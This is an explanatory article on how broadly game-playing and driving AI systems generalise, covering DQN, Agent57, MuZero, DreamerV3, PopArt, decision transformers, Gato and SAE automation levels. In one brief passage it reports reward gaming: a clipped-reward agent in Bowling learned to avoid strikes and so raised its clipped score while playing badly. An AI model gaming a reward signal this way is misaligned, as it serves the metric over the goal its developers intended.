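# How broadly single AI systems learn: agents that play many computer games or drive in varied conditions

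## What it means for one system to be broad

Many of the AI systems that play computer games or drive cars learn to do so, either from recordings of people or from practice. Computer games are useful for studying how wide a range of tasks one such system can handle, because there are thousands of them, each with its own rules, controls and scoring. Driving is useful for studying how well a system handles varied conditions, because the task stays roughly the same everywhere while roads, weather, signs and the habits of other drivers change from place to place. Some formal definitions of intelligence measure it by success across many environments, so a claim that a system is broad can matter a good deal, but such claims are often ambiguous.

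The claim "one AI plays fifty games" is ambiguous. Its developers may have used the same training method to produce fifty separate networks, each good at one game. They may have trained one network on all fifty games. Or they may have trained one network on all fifty and found that it could also play a fifty-first.

Published descriptions often don't specify whether "one system" means one method or one trained network. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, write that DQN, an early system from the AI laboratory DeepMind, "learned to play 49 different games" for the Atari 2600 console. This is true of DQN as a method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer was a single network that learned 41 Atari games, and its developers then trained it further on five more to test how well it adapted. *AI for Games in the Foundation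 Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), treats using one method across games and training one network on many games as different achievements that support different claims.

### How these systems learn

A policy is the learned rule a system uses to turn what it observes into actions. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock out bricks, the policy takes in the last few frames of the picture and outputs a move of the bat. In a car, it takes in camera images and the current speed and outputs steering and braking. The policies discussed here are neural networks, and a network's weights are the numbers that training sets. Two cars running the same weights have the same policy. If two networks share a design but have different weights, their policies differ and they may be good at entirely different things.

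Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, the game returns a reward such as points, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make actions that lead to reward more likely. A Breakout network begins with random movements, occasionally hits the ball by luck, and after enough games hits it nearly every time. A driving policy can learn the same way in a simulator, where crashes do no harm.

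Imitation learning needs no score. Developers record people playing or driving and train the policy to reproduce the action the person took in each situation. But most recordings of play show only the screen, not which keys the player pressed. To get around this, Video PreTraining, a project on the building game Minecraft, trained a network on a small set of recordings with known key presses, then used it to infer the missing key presses for a much larger body of online video. A policy trained by imitation inherits the uneven skill of the people who made the recordings, while reinforcement learning can fit a policy too closely to the rewards and rules it trained on.

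Developers often combine the two. Luo and colleagues describe Gamer, a 2026 agent that trained first on about 2,400 hours of gameplay and then on about 1,000 hours of annotated play in the role-playing game *Honkai: Star Rail*. The last stage was reinforcement learning. On two side quests absent from its training, its success rate at reaching checkable milestones rose from 34% after the first stage to 80% after the last on one quest, and from 48% to 84% on the other.

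Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on something new. For example, a network that plays Pong might then practise Breakout, or a driving network trained in one city might then train on recordings from another. A zero-shot test measures how well a network handles the new game or city without this further training. Driving companies often use "zero-shot" more loosely, to mean only that they did no tuning for the particular city, however much similar driving the network had already trained on.

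Many of today's game-playing agents are vision-language models, general-purpose models that take in text and images and answer in text. These models can't press keys themselves, so developers connect them to the game through software called a harness, which sends the model screenshots or descriptions, carries out the moves it chooses and often keeps notes for later. In AgenticSTS, a system for the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, the harness supplies a limited selection of game knowledge, summaries of past play and strategic advice before each decision, instead of an ever-growing transcript. The same model can score quite differently in another harness, so a benchmark score, as Luo and colleagues put it, "describes the configured system, not just its base model".

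### Five questions to ask of any result

1. What carries over from one game or place to the next: the training method, the weights, or the weights plus a memory?
2. What did the developers hold out of training: a level, a variant of the rules, a whole game, a city, a country?
3. What adaptation did they allow in the new setting?
4. What did the interface supply: pixels and keys, or the state of the game and ready-made commands?
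5. Which human does the comparison use?

When only the method carries over between games, each new game requires a new round of training. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) puts the training time at about a week on one graphics processor per Atari game, or more than a year for all 61 games in its set. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) cut a DQN run to nine hours on a desktop machine. Such results are evidence that the method does not need redesigning for each game, but nothing the network trained on Pong has learned is passed to the one trained on Breakout.

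When one network shares its weights across games, learning one game can help with another, but it may not. A large network could instead learn fifty games as fifty unrelated skills, and only a test on something new would reveal this. Memory also makes breadth harder to judge. REGENT, an agent that Luo and colleagues discuss, keeps its weights fixed in a new game and looks up recorded examples of play from that game that match the current situation. It needs no fine-tuning, but somebody has to have played the game first.

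The second question is what counts as new. A new game isn't always a harder test than a new level, because a new mode of a familiar game can change the rules substantially, and two games with different titles may share their controls and aims. Gamer's side quests, for instance, were new tasks in a game it had trained on heavily. For a driving system, a quiet town abroad may be a smaller change than a crowded city centre at home. If a model has trained on much of the internet, it is hard to be sure that any famous game was held out, because walkthroughs, code and recorded play may have been in the training data.

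The amount of adaptation a system needs matters as well as the kind. A system that plays a new game well after ten minutes and one that needs a thousand hours have both adapted, but they differ in sample efficiency, the amount of experience a system needs before it performs well. Developers also choose how many attempts to count. Success on the first attempt is a stronger result than the best of several runs, and readers cannot tell from a percentage alone which one was reported.

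A surprising share of an agent's performance can come from its interface. SIMA 2, DeepMind's agent for 3D games, receives the picture on the screen and uses an ordinary keyboard and mouse, according to Moufarek and Bolton. Other agents receive a written list of what they are carrying and which moves are legal, and they issue commands such as "go to the nearest tree" that conventional code carries out. In one controlled study of the dungeon game *NetHack*, agents got nearly three times as far zero-shot with a supplied library of such commands as with the game's basic actions. The people who wrote the library deserve part of the credit for that gain. Some tests also help the agent by stopping the game while the model computes its next move. In driving, a detailed map prepared in advance gives the car some of the information that a visitor to an unfamiliar street would have to work out.

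### Which human? The human-normalised score

Atari games keep score on wildly different scales, so researchers usually convert the points into a percentage before comparing games:

human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Game scores are scaled so that random button-pressing gets 0% and, in the version in Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a professional games tester gets 100%. Subtracting the random score removes the points that take no skill to earn.

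In DeepMind's 2015 results for Breakout, which *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* reprints, random play scored 1.7 points, the human tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN's margin over random play was therefore 399.5 points, or 1,327% of the tester's 30.1-point margin.

It is better to read that figure as thirteen times one tester's margin over random play than as thirteen times human ability. A small margin inflates the percentage. In Video Pinball, random play scored 16,257 and the tester 17,298, so DQN's 42,684 came out at 2,539%, even though it was less than two and a half times the tester's score. In Breakout, DQN scored more than twelve times as much as the tester, but the percentage was about half as large. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploring a labyrinth, DQN scored no points and got 0%. A few very large percentages can therefore greatly raise an average over many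 games, so the median is usually a safer summary.

The human tester had about two hours of practice on each game. Toromanoff and colleagues call this a beginner's baseline and propose using world records instead. DQN's Breakout score of 401.2 is 1,327% on the tester's scale, but about 46% when measured against the record of 864 in their table. Rainbow, a successor to DQN, had a median of roughly 200% on the tester's scale and 4.2% on the record scale. The choice of human still mattered for Agent57, a 2020 system whose paper is subtitled "Outperforming the Atari human benchmark". According to *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023), it beat the world record in 18 of 57 games.

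World records are a harsh standard. Record holders played for hours at a stretch, whereas DQN's test games stopped after five minutes. Each record was also set by a specialist, and almost no single person would come near 100% across the whole set. Records are a fair standard for claiming that a machine plays a game better than anyone alive, but for a claim about breadth, the more natural comparison is one person who plays many games. Neither scale is based on the best such person.

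### The terms for driving

All five questions apply to cars, but driving, unlike games, also raises the question of who is watching the road. The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International. Its central term for breadth is "operational design domain", the conditions in which the makers of a driving system intend it to work. These can be very narrow. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Another is a truck that carries parts along a prescribed route from a port to a distribution centre 30 miles away. According to the law firm Sidley, a draft of new United Nations rules would have manufacturers describe the domain's geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting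 and other road users.

The standard also sorts driving features into levels by how they divide the driving between the system and a person. At Levels 1 and 2 the system helps with steering, speed or both, while a human driver monitors it, corrects its mistakes and does the rest of the driving. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its domain, but a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures within that domain, if necessary by bringing the car to a safe stop, so even someone in the driver's seat is a passenger. At Level 5 the system is not limited to a domain and can handle every road situation that a human driver could manage.

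The levels depend on the role the design gives the human, not on how people behave. A driver who stops paying attention in a Level 2 car is still its driver. Even people in the industry can easily confuse the categories. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes involving either Level 2 driver assistance or automated driving at Levels 3 to 5, and it has found that some reports list one as the other.

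A higher level of driving automation does not make a system broader. A Level 4 shuttle may operate on only one campus, while a Level 2 feature may work on many roads because a human is there to catch its errors. When a company announces that its software drives in fifty cities, the meaning of that number depends on whether a person supervised every mile or the cars drove empty.

A driverless car may still get human help. SAE International's standard allows for remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises a car that cannot resolve a situation alone. In one of the standard's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and the assistant looks through the cameras, identifies an empty bag and tells the car to proceed, but the car still does the driving. If the remote person steers and brakes in real time, SAE International calls that remote driving and does not count it as automation.

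Regulators have begun to choose which human driving systems should be compared with. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that such systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. A related UN Regulation is still in draft. Under the notice that the United Nations (2026) sent out on 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. A competent driver is a lower standard than a world-record holder, but harder to quantify, because no one has given that driver two hours' practice and recorded a score.

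## One training method used on many games separately

DQN (deep Q-network) is the best-known example of a single method that learned many games one at a time. It used the same settings for all 49 of its Atari games but trained a new network for each. Later methods kept this approach while overcoming many of DQN's failures, and the most broadly applied of them were used well beyond Atari.

### How DQN learns from the screen

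The network takes in the last four frames of the game as small greyscale pictures and outputs one number for each joystick action. Each number estimates the total reward still to come if the player takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor, γ, of 0.99, a point earned 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 of an immediate point. DQN usually takes the action with the highest number, but it occasionally moves at random so that it can discover actions it has underrated.

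These estimates are meaningless at first. DQN improves them by checking each one against what happened a step later. Suppose the player takes an action, receives a reward r and sees a new screen s′. The estimate for that action should then move towards

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where Q(s′, a′) is the network's estimate for action a′ on the new screen, and the maximum runs over all the actions available there. If the game has just ended, the target is simply r. Say the network valued a move at 5.0, the move broke a brick worth one point, and the best estimate on the next screen is 4.8. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 4.8, or about 5.75, so training nudges the weights to raise the estimate from 5.0 towards 5.75. Most of that target is still a guess, but it includes one real reward. Over many updates, the value of breaking a brick spreads back to the earlier bat movements that made it possible.

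On its own, this procedure is unstable. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a network that trained on them in order would fit the last few seconds of play and get worse at everything else. DQN therefore stores its experiences (screen, action, reward, next screen) and trains on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. When DeepMind turned off replay, performance deteriorated severely, according to Google Research. DQN also computes its targets with a separate copy of the network that it refreshes only occasionally. Without that copy, every update would change the target as well as the estimate, and the values could swing back and forth.

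According to Papernotes' *Nature DQN*, a commentary on DeepMind's 2015 paper, DQN beat earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. On 29 games it reached at least 75% of the human tester's level, the paper's threshold for human-level play. It fell short of that threshold on the other 20, which later accounts sometimes omit. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), for example, credits DQN with "a level of play equal to humans for 49 of the games".

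DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge because it relied on random joystick movements to find rewards. The player has to climb ladders, jump past a skull and reach a key before scoring any points, which random movements almost never achieve. If every reward so far has been zero, the training targets contain no information about which moves are good, so more training of the same kind doesn't help.

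Using the same settings for every game also had a drawback. A brick in Breakout is worth a few points, while a target in another game may be worth thousands, so DQN and many of its successors clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. Toromanoff and colleagues describe how this hurt play in Bowling, where a perfect run of strikes earns a single reward of 300 points, which clipping reduces to 1. Their agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one, which raised its clipped score even though it played badly by the game's real score.

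### Agent57: rewarding novelty

By 2019 several methods could beat the human tester on about 50 of the 57 games in the standard set, but they failed on different games, often completely. In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) traced the remaining failures to two problems. The first is that in games like Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, the player may need hundreds of actions to reach a first reward. The second is working out which actions mattered. In Skiing, for example, the player gets a five-second penalty for each missed gate but learns the total only at the bottom of the hill.

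Agent57 deals with the lack of rewards by adding some of its own:

total reward = game reward + β × novelty bonus

The bonus is large when the current screen differs from those the agent has already seen in the same attempt, and larger still if such screens have been rare throughout training. This rewards the agent for entering the next room even if it hasn't scored any points. Never Give Up, the agent's direct predecessor, also used this bonus, but it practiced many levels of exploration equally, whether or not they were helping.

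Agent57 instead learns which of its 32 settings to use. Each setting pairs a value of β with a discount factor between 0.99 and 0.9999. With the lowest discount factor, rewards matter over roughly 100 decisions, or about seven seconds of play. With the highest, they matter over roughly 10,000 decisions, or about eleven minutes. Before each attempt, a simple controller picks a setting, favouring those that have recently produced high game scores but sometimes choosing at random. On Skiing it soon settled on a long horizon. On Gravitar it began with exploratory settings and short horizons, then moved to longer horizons. Fixing a long horizon by hand for every game made a related agent very unstable. Because the controller adapts using only the game score, Agent57 can treat each game differently and still count as one method.

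A further change used separate networks to estimate game reward and novelty. Badia and colleagues illustrate the reason with a room that is empty except for one coin, where picking up the coin ends the attempt. A player who wants points should walk straight to the coin, while one who wants novelty should visit every other square and avoid the coin. Both strategies were hard to represent in a single network. With separate networks, the agent's score on the game Surround rose from about the level of random play to nearly optimal.

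Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to pass the human reference on all 57 games. It passed the reference on 51 games within 5 billion frames of practice per game, which is more than two and a half years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. Skiing took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years, while the human tester practiced for two hours.

Later work sharply reduced the amount of play needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presented MEME, a successor to Agent57, and "200x faster" refers to its improvement in sample efficiency. On the game Alien, where the tester scored 7,128, Agent57 had reached only about 3,100 after a billion frames. MEME reached about 41,000 after 200 million frames, which is still 39 days of play.

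### MuZero: planning with a learned model

DQN and Agent57 learn how good actions are without learning to predict what the game will do next. An older line of research began by giving programs the rules. In General Game Playing, which dates from 2005, a program receives a game's rules in a formal language and must play without help from its programmers. The General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI) extended the idea to small arcade-style games, and originally gave programs a simulator for trying out moves before making them. Luo and colleagues write that in both, the solver "keeps its reasoning machinery when the formal game changes". This is a real form of breadth, and it requires no lengthy practice on each new game. But somebody has to supply the rules or the simulator, which an Atari player working only from the screen doesn't have.

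MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns a substitute for the game simulator. It builds on AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that used the known rules of chess, shogi and Go to search through future moves. MuZero converts the screen or board into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A learned model then predicts the next hidden state and the reward for any possible action. MuZero also estimates how promising each state is and which moves are worth exploring from it. It uses these predictions to search through many possible sequences of moves, concentrating on the promising ones, and plays the move that comes out best.

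Training pushes the predicted rewards towards the rewards the game gave, and the predicted moves and values towards the results of search and play. The hidden states don't have to look like the game, so they can leave out a background that never affects the score. This saves effort, but the model learns little about parts of the game unrelated to reward.

MuZero achieved the best Atari results of its time and superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go, again with separate training for each game, but it did not solve exploration. In the scores that Badia and colleagues reprint, it got 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, 0 on Pitfall! and 0.4 on Venture. On Skiing it scored −29,968, far worse than random play at −17,098. Search can find a good route to a reward that the model predicts, but if the agent has never found a reward, its model gives the search little guidance.

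### DreamerV3: practising inside predictions

DreamerV3, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, also learns a model of its surroundings. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes three networks that train together. A world model learns from real play to compress what the agent observes, reconstruct the original picture and predict the consequences of actions. An actor chooses actions, and a critic estimates the rewards that will follow. The actor and critic learn from sequences of about 16 steps generated by the world model, using the critic's estimate for rewards beyond the last step. In the real game, the actor chooses actions without searching ahead, unlike MuZero.

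Most of DreamerV3's performance came from learning to reconstruct what it observed. Performance fell far more when the researchers stopped this objective from shaping the world model than when they stopped reward signals from doing so. This may help the method work on many different tasks, since every task provides observations to learn from, even one that seldom gives a reward.

The researchers tested DreamerV3 with the same hyperparameters on more than 150 tasks in eight groups, including Atari, maze-like 3D worlds and simulated robots. Hyperparameters are the settings that developers choose before training, such as how large each adjustment to the weights should be. Keeping them the same meant handling the differences in reward scale that had led DQN's developers to clip its rewards. DreamerV3 predicts rewards by spreading probability over a fixed set of values, which are finely spaced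 near zero and exponentially further apart as they grow. The size of a training adjustment then depends on those probabilities rather than on the size of the game's rewards, and the agent can still tell a large reward from a small one.

With this single configuration, DreamerV3 matched or beat methods that specialists had tuned for each group of tasks. It still trained separate networks for each task, whereas Gato used one network for many tasks. The configuration was also not quite identical across tasks. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, lists different amounts of training per step of experience for different benchmarks, and a smaller network for the robot-control tasks. These differences mostly concern computing budgets and are much smaller changes than redesigning the method for each task.

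DreamerV3 covers more kinds of task, but it still falls short of the human reference on some Atari games. After 200 million frames per game, it scored 1,852 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the human reference is 4,753. It scored 0 on Pitfall! and did about as badly as MuZero on Skiing. Agent57 passed the reference on all three games, but with up to several hundred times as much practice.

DreamerV3's result in Minecraft drew the most attention. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, smelt the iron and then dig deep underground, in a landscape the game generates afresh each time. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 had no human recordings to copy and received one point for each of 12 milestones along the way. It found at least one diamond in each of its ten training runs within 100 million steps, which took about nine days on a single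 graphics processor. None of the other methods compared found any.

The agent found diamonds during training, but not regularly. By the end of training, it obtained one in 0.4% of its attempts, Hafner and colleagues reported in 2023. The interface also helped by letting the agent make tools with single commands instead of through the game's menus, and by giving it a count of every item it carried. Blocks broke much faster than in the ordinary game, where a player may have to hold the mouse button down for hundreds of consecutive steps to break one. Hafner and colleagues put the chance that an agent choosing at random among 25 actions would do this for 400 steps at about 1 in 10^560. They reasonably argue that holding down a button is not what makes Minecraft interesting, but the agent still learned "from scratch" in a simplified version of the game.

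Its successor, Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), dropped these simplifications. It works from the screen image, uses ordinary mouse and keyboard actions, and has to make its tools through the game's own menus. But it learns from recordings of human play instead of discovering everything for itself.

### What "human-level on Atari" means

A method that trains separately on each game produces a long list of scores, and much depends on how its developers summarise them. Suppose two methods get the following human-normalised scores on five games:

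| Method | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Game 5 | Mean | Median | Worst game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 2,000% | 300% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 478% | 90% | 0% |
| Steady | 180% | 150% | 130% | 120% | 110% | 138% | 130% | 110% |

The uneven method's mean score is more than three times the steady method's, although it has learned nothing on two of the games. The median reflects this failure better, and the score on the worst game makes it obvious. But a high median can hide the failure too. If the uneven method improved from 90% to 150% on Game 3, its median would be 150%, higher than the steady method's, and it would still be unable to play Games 4 and 5.

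Badia and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared MuZero with Agent57. MuZero had the higher mean (5,662% against 4,766%) and the higher median (2,382% against 1,933%). Its score of 27,469% on Beam Rider alone added about 480 percentage points to its mean. But at the 5th percentile, Agent57 scored 117% and MuZero 0.03%. Badia and colleagues therefore also capped each game at 100% before averaging, so that a high score on one game could not make up for failure at another. On that measure Agent57 scored 100% and MuZero about 90%. The capped average and the number of games passed are more relevant to claims about breadth than the uncapped mean or median.

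The claim that Agent57 beat the human reference on all 57 games is less secure than it sounds. On Skiing it averaged −4,203 against the human's −4,337, a lead of 134 points, but the standard deviation between runs was 608. On Private Eye it averaged 79,716 against 69,571, with a standard deviation of nearly 30,000. Some individual runs may well have scored below the human. The reported figures also come from the best point in training, which overstates the performance of an agent whose scores rise and fall.

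The human tester's scores are a low reference point. Toromanoff and colleagues found that the median human world record was about 4,400% on the scale that sets the tester's score at 100%. They then rescaled the scores so that random play was 0% and the world record was 100%, and tested Rainbow-IQN, their own improvement on the Rainbow agent, on 58 games. Its median score was 3.1%, and it beat the record on only four games. After Agent57 appeared, *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) likewise argued that agents were still far from superhuman.

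Test conditions can matter as much as which human the agent is compared with. Atari games are deterministic, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of moves. Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow with a 25% chance that the console would repeat the previous action, and also removed some game-specific help during training. Its median score fell from 4.2% of the record scale to 2.6%, a drop nearly as large as the improvement from DQN to Rainbow. Time limits also distort comparisons. In an easy game like Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so it scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in five. In Asterix, the software resets the score when it reaches a million, so an agent that plays almost perfectly can have a lower recorded score than a weaker one.

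## One network trained on many games at once

Agent57 and DreamerV3 are trained from scratch on each game. A specialist in Breakout can use all its weights for that game, while a generalist has to use the same weights for Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and every other game in its training. An adjustment that improves the generalist's play in one game can therefore worsen its play in another, or improve it if the two games have something in common.

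### Why games compete for the same weights

Part of the problem is the difference in reward scales that led DQN's developers to clip rewards. Larger rewards tend to produce larger adjustments to the weights, so a game that gives thousands of points changes a shared network much more than one that gives single points. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained IMPALA, a DeepMind system that gathers experience from many games in parallel, on 57 Atari games at once. Its median human-normalised score was 59.7% with clipped rewards but only 0.3% with the games' real rewards, which means that with real rewards it learned practically nothing on at least half of the games.

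Clipping is only a partial fix, because a game that awards a point every second still produces much larger totals than one that awards a point every minute. The totals also grow as the agent improves, so nobody can work out the right scale for each game in advance.

Even with equal scales, two games may need opposite changes to the same weights, a problem known as interference. For each game, training computes a gradient, the direction in which to move the weights. If two gradients partly oppose each other, adding them cancels some of the progress on both games. A method called PCGrad removes the opposing part. When the product g₁ · g₂ is negative, it replaces g₁ with

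g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) × g₂

In a toy network with two weights, suppose training on Pong would change them by g₁ = (3, 1) and training on Breakout by g₂ = (−1, 1). Since g₁ · g₂ is −2 and ‖g₂‖² is 2, PCGrad subtracts (−2/2)g₂ from g₁. Pong's change becomes (2, 2), which no longer works against Breakout's. PCGrad then corrects Breakout's change in the same way.

It isn't clear how often such surgery is necessary. *AlphaNIST* (2026), a robot-assembly project, cites evidence that jointly trained policies succeeded less often than separately trained ones on robot manipulation tasks. It also cites a later finding by Kurin and colleagues that plain shared networks with standard regularisation can match the specialised methods. Developers can also avoid the conflict by training specialist networks first and then teaching one network to copy them all, a method called distillation. *Conflict-Aware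 Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization* (2026) proposes a version of this for vision-language models that play games.

### PopArt: a separate scale for each game

PopArt deals with the first problem, unequal rewards. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced it to replace DQN's reward clipping, and Hessel and colleagues extended it to one network playing many games.

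Along with its policy, their network has a value estimate, which predicts the return, meaning the total discounted reward still to come. For each game *i*, PopArt keeps a running mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of the returns. The network outputs a normalised number nᵢ, which PopArt converts into points:

value estimate = σᵢ × nᵢ + μᵢ

The error that drives learning is then also in normalised units:

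error = (return − μᵢ) / σᵢ − nᵢ

In the experiments, the mean for Crazy Climber rose above 2,500, while the mean for Bowling never passed 15. Suppose Crazy Climber has a mean of 2,500 and a standard deviation of 500, and Bowling has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. In each game the network predicts the mean but does one standard deviation better, getting 3,000 in Crazy Climber and 15 in Bowling. The raw errors are 500 and 5, so Crazy Climber would affect the weights a hundred times as much, whereas in normalised units both errors are 1.

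The means and standard deviations change as the agent improves, and each change would alter every value estimate, including those that were already right. Suppose the network outputs 0.6 for a Bowling screen when the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 5, which gives an estimate of 5 × 0.6 + 10 = 13 points. If the mean changes to 11 and the standard deviation to 8, the same output would stand for 15.8 points. PopArt therefore adjusts the network's last layer at the same time, so that the output becomes 0.25 and the estimate stays at 8 × 0.25 + 11 = 13.

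Each game has its own value output, but all games share one policy. The network needs the value outputs only during training, so when it plays, it receives no label for the game and has to recognise the game from the screen.

PopArt raised IMPALA's median score from 59.7% to 110.7% with clipped rewards, and from 0.3% to 107.0% with unclipped rewards. To test whether the extra value outputs alone explained the gain, Hessel and colleagues gave IMPALA separate value outputs without the rescaling, and this version did slightly worse than the original IMPALA. They believed theirs was the first single network to pass the median human score on the full set of 57 games.

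The network trained on 11.4 billion frames and outperformed 57 separate DQN agents that trained on 200 million frames each, the same total. But the researchers ran 24 copies at once to tune the settings, and the frame count covers only one of them, so it understates the total training used.

### Treating play as a sequence to predict

The Multi-Game Decision Transformer avoids much of this trouble by learning from recordings, as a language model learns from text. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, reads a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, turned Atari play into such a sequence by cutting each frame into 36 patches and adding one token each for the return still to come, the action and the immediate reward. The network takes in four frames at a time, or 156 tokens, and learns to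 predict the returns, actions and rewards.

All games share one set of tokens. Rewards are −1, 0 or 1, and returns are whole numbers from −20 to 100. The network predicts these values as categories, which keeps high-scoring games from dominating training, as in DreamerV3.

The recordings came from DQN agents as they learned 41 games. They contain 4.1 billion steps, from the agents' early random play to their best, so a network that simply imitated them would copy much bad play. The return token helps the network avoid this. During training, the network learns which actions tend to precede high returns and which tend to precede low ones. When it plays, the software specifies a high return and the network supplies an action that fits.

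Asking for the maximum every time would not work, because a return of 100 may be impossible from the current screen. Xu and Lee (2022), in *Training Generalist Agents with Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, explain that earlier decision transformers needed a person to choose a sensible target for each task. The multi-game version predicts how likely each return is, then tilts those predictions upwards:

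new weight of a return R = P(R) × exp(10 × (R + 20) / 120)

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 80% to a return of 10 and 20% to a return of 40. After the tilt, the chance of picking 40 is about 75%. The tilt boosts a return of 100 by far the most, but if the network gave it a one-in-a-million chance, the software would still pick it less than once in a thousand tries. The network then chooses an action to match the selected return, and the process repeats at the next step.

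The decision transformer beat plain imitation, which used the same kind of network without returns, on 31 of the 41 games. It also benefited from the poor play in the recordings. When Lee and colleagues kept only the top 10% of attempts, plain imitation improved, but the decision transformer got worse. In a number of games, its best attempts also beat the best score in the recordings, though that comparison used only its top three attempts and so overstates its performance.

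### How it compared with specialists

The largest version had 200 million weights and scored 126% of the human reference across the 41 games, compared with 101% for the play in its training data. These figures are interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the games by score. Models trained on a single game scored highest. Among models trained on all the games, the decision transformer scored well above a DQN-style method that learned by playing them itself.

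The score rose steadily with network size, from 10 million to 40 million to 200 million weights. Conservative Q-learning, an offline method closer to DQN, did not improve with size. Lee and colleagues attribute this to instability in methods that learn from their own estimates, but the limit may not be permanent. According to Kim (cited in full below), Nauman and colleagues have since found that larger networks learn many Atari games efficiently when they predict values as categories and use regularisation.

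Like a median, an interquartile mean can hide failures, and the raw scores contain several:

| Game | Multi-Game Decision Transformer | Plain imitation | DQN-style practice on all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 291 | 186 | 33 |
| Seaquest | 5,174 | 1,176 | 1,415 |
| Bank Heist | 5 | 63 | 1,070 |
| Video Pinball | 1,008 | 1,141 | 85,351 |

In Video Pinball, the decision transformer scored far below the random-play score in DeepMind's 2015 results. The choice of games helped the model overall, because Lee and colleagues included only games on which DQN had clearly beaten random play. This left out Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge.

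### Gato: beyond Atari

DeepMind's Gato, also from 2022, applied sequence prediction to a much wider range of tasks. DeepMind turned text, images, button presses and robot joint movements into tokens, and trained one network of about 1.2 billion weights on 604 tasks. Gato could use the same weights to play Atari, caption photographs, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

Gato got at least halfway from random performance to the expert's on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. That is a modest threshold, and many of the tasks were variations on a few kinds of simulated control. Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games and more than doubled it in 11. The specialist agents that produced its training data still performed better.

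Users could not specify a high return for Gato, as they could for the decision transformer. Gato was trained on recordings of control tasks that nearly all showed good play, and Lee and colleagues point out that it also needed a prompt of expert play to start a task. Its developers had hoped such a prompt would be enough to teach it a new task, but its memory of 1,024 tokens was too short to hold a useful demonstration, so they fine-tuned it on recordings of each new task instead. Training on other tasks first helped with some new tasks, but not with the Atari game Boxing, which looked quite different from most of Gato's training data.

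### Shared knowledge or skills side by side?

A network that plays many games well may have learned them as separate skills. One test is whether it learns another game faster than it would have without the earlier training.

Lee and colleagues ran this test on five held-out games: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. For each game, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on 1% of the recordings, which comes to at least nine hours of play. The paper's abstract mentions up to 46 games, but the experiments train 41 together and these five one at a time. The pretrained decision transformer did best on all five. That result alone is hard to credit to pretraining, because the comparison without pretraining used a different method, conservative Q-learning. But conservative Q-learning also did better with pretraining than without, and that comparison is fair. Something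 learned on the 41 games was useful on the other five, which included mazes and shooting games much like those in training.

The best recent evidence on the drawbacks of sharing one network across games comes from *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026). Kim trained networks that, like DreamerV3's world model, predict what a game will do next. Some learned from one Atari game and others from all 26, using 100,000 recorded steps, or about two hours of play, from each game.

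The specialists, each the same size as the generalist, predicted more accurately in all four games that Kim compared in detail. Kim attributes this to the generalist having to divide its capacity among 26 games. The comparison is a little unfair to the generalist, since the 26 specialists together have 26 times as many weights.

Joint training also avoided a problem with larger single-game models, which predicted worse in some games. The single-game models ranged from about 6 million to 300 million weights. Larger ones predicted better in 12 games and about the same in six. In another six, including Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, they predicted worse because they memorised their two hours of data instead of learning how the game worked. In Pong and Q*bert, increasing the size worsened predictions at first and then improved them. Once the joint models were large enough to fit the training data,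 making them larger, up to about 1.2 billion weights, improved the predictions for each game or left them unchanged.

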